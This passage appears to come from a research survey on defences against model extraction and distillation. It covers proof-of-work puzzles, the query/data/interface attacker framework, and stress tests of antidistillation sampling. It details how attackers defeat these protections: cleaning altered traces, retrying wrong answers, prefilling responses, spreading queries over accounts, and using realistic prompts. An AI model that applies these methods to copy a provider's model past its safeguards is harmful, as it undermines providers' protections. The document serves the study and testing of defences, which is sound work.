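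To estimate leakage, the provider trains between 50 and 250 "teacher" models on separate parts of the training data and has them vote on each query. If nearly all of them agree, the answer depends little on any one part of the data and the estimated leakage is low, whereas disagreement gives a high estimate. The provider adds up the estimates for each user, compares the total with that of a normal customer after the same number of queries, and makes the puzzles exponentially harder as the gap widens.

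The table gives the total time for all queries in seconds and the percentage accuracy of a model trained on the answers. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits. The MixMatch attacker has images from the same source as the customers' and trains on unlabelled images as well.

| Data set | User | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Customer | 10,000 | 74 | 84 | 98.4 |
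| MNIST | Attacker with ImageNet photographs | 10,000 | 74 | 21,283 | 98.7 |
| MNIST | MixMatch attacker | 8,000 | 59 | 67 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Customer | 9,000 | 148 | 182 | 65.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Attacker with CIFAR-100 images | 30,000 | 494 | 86,185 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Attacker with artificial images | 20 million | 322,000 | 2,950,000 | 87.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch attacker | 8,000 | 132 | 163 | 91.7 |

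Customers waited 14 to 23 per cent longer and received unperturbed answers. Attackers with unrelated images took 174 to 289 times as long, and the attacker with artificial images took about 9 times as long. But the MixMatch attacker was delayed no more than a customer and got the best copy on both data sets. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023) also objects that proof of work does little against an attack that needs few queries.

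The difficulty of the puzzles also depends on the wrong kind of leakage, because the teachers' disagreement measures what an answer reveals about the training data, not about θ. As a result, harder puzzles mostly go to unfamiliar inputs. Dziedzic and colleagues tested an attacker who picked queries estimated to require little computation. This reduced the computation needed but usually also made the copy less accurate.

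Even the longest times in the table are modest for a company. The 86,185 seconds are about one day's work for one computer, and an attacker can solve many puzzles in parallel. Because the difficulty rises exponentially with each account's excess, spreading the queries over many accounts reduces the total work. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the difficulty of each query's puzzle separately to prevent this, but leave testing it to future work.

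### Three dimensions of an attacker

A defence can thus look strong or weak depending on which attacker the test assumes. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, propose that every evaluation should specify three things:

- The query budget Q is the total number of requests the attacker can make.
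- The data budget D is the number of distinct prompts the attacker has.
- The interface profile P describes what the attacker can send, how the provider processes the output and what comes back.

Earlier work usually described an attacker only by the number of queries, assuming each prompt was sent once. The framework separates the total number of queries, Q, from the number of distinct prompts, D, because good prompts are hard to write but easy to resend. It sets no limit on computation on the attacker's own machines, because the provider cannot control it.

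The interface changes over time. Anthropic used to let customers supply the first words of Claude's response, a feature called prefill, but removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. DeepSeek still offers it. Providers also process outputs in ways that customers may not notice. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code from Anthropic's Claude Code showed that the service sometimes inserted fake tool definitions into its instructions and summarised the model's reasoning between tool uses to defend against distillation.

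### A stress test of antidistillation sampling

Antidistillation sampling, which steers a model towards tokens that should harm a student, looked strong in its first tests. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) reports that, at the same teacher accuracy, students learned much less from traces produced this way than from traces sampled at a higher temperature, which makes the model's choices more random. In the original set-up, lowering the teacher's accuracy by about 20 per cent lowered the student's by about 40 per cent, at times below that of a student with no distillation.

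Libon and colleagues changed the attacker but kept the same models and the same 5,231 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They considered only settings that left the teacher at least 70 per cent accurate.

The first tests used the original attacker, who sends each prompt once. The altered traces often contain long runs of repeated nonsense, which a simple program can delete. Deleting them was enough to make distillation worthwhile again at every strength tested. Using another language model to pick out stray tokens for deletion worked better still, and the student then lost only about as much accuracy as the teacher. Inserting phrases such as "hmm" and "wait" into the cleaned traces hardly helped.

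In the next experiment, the attacker could ask again, up to twice, when an answer was wrong. This added little when there were only as many queries as prompts (Q = D), because repeats used up queries for other prompts. With at least twice as many queries as prompts, the student recovered almost completely at the three weakest settings of the defence. This attacker must be able to recognise a wrong answer, which is easy for school mathematics or programs with tests but harder for open-ended writing.

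Libon and colleagues suggest basing a test's query budget on customers' own behaviour, since honest customers will also have to ask again if the defence makes more answers wrong. A teacher that is right 70 per cent of the time on every problem needs 1.43 attempts on average to give a correct answer. One that is right 95 per cent of the time on half the problems and 45 per cent on the others needs 1.64. Strengthening the defence therefore increases the number of queries the provider has to treat as normal. At the stronger settings, an attacker allowed as many attempts as customers recovered nearly all of the student's accuracy.

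The final experiment changed the interface to let the attacker begin every response with the word "First". This raised the student's accuracy by about 5 percentage points at every budget, and with enough queries the recovery was almost complete at all strengths of the defence. The defence has the most influence where the teacher gives several tokens similar probabilities. A sensible opening word makes the following tokens more predictable, which leaves the defence less room to alter the output.

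Other tests support the same conclusion. Allouah and colleagues let the student give more weight to the traces with the highest estimated learning value. On GSM8K and MATH, defences protected much less against this student than against a passive one, and the advantage of antidistillation sampling over a method that needs less compute narrowed substantially. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained the student further with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. Antidistillation sampling could seem effective after distillation alone but fail after this extra step.

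*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes a defence that corrupts the style of the reasoning traces. An attacker can try to clean the traces by paraphrasing them, but doing so with a model called DIPPER did not restore the student's accuracy. The paper describes DIPPER as a legacy attack, though, and anyone copying a frontier model can use a much better rewriter.

### The same dimensions for other defences

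The table applies the framework to defences from earlier sections. The last column gives a change in the attacker that the earlier analysis found, or suggests, would weaken the defence.

| Defence | Query budget | Data budget | Interface | Change that weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grana's query perturbation | Unlimited | Any inputs | Numerical answers | Some real outcomes |
| GraphRP | Ten per training graph | Mostly unfamiliar graphs | Probabilities | Real graphs like the customers' |
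| MeCo | 8 to 200 million | Mainly artificial images | Probabilities or labels | Real images |
| Order Disguise | 20 to 500 | Inputs distributed like the customers' | Numerical answers to one batch | Evenly spread inputs |
| ModelGuard-W | 50,000 | Public photographs | Probabilities | Recovery of the clean scores |
| LADS | 1 million over 50 accounts | 1,000 image classes | Generated images | A separate subject for each account |

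For GraphRP and MeCo, the type of input matters more than the number of queries. A count of distinct prompts doesn't capture the type of input, so D needs a description of where the prompts come from. Companies that forward their own users' requests get realistic prompts at almost no cost. Moonshot reportedly forwarded 300,000 requests, nearly 60 times the number of prompts in the test of antidistillation sampling.

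An attacker can recover ModelGuard's clean scores through computation alone, without extra queries, prompts or access. The framework doesn't count that computation against the attacker, so a fair test of ModelGuard-W would have to include this recovery from the start.

None of the three dimensions covers what the attacker's model has learned before the first query. In the ten-weight linear example, starting from a closely related model helped the attacker as much as 1,000 responses. Two attackers with the same Q, D and P could therefore end up with very different copies, so a provider would need to test its defence against the strongest starting model a rival is likely to have.
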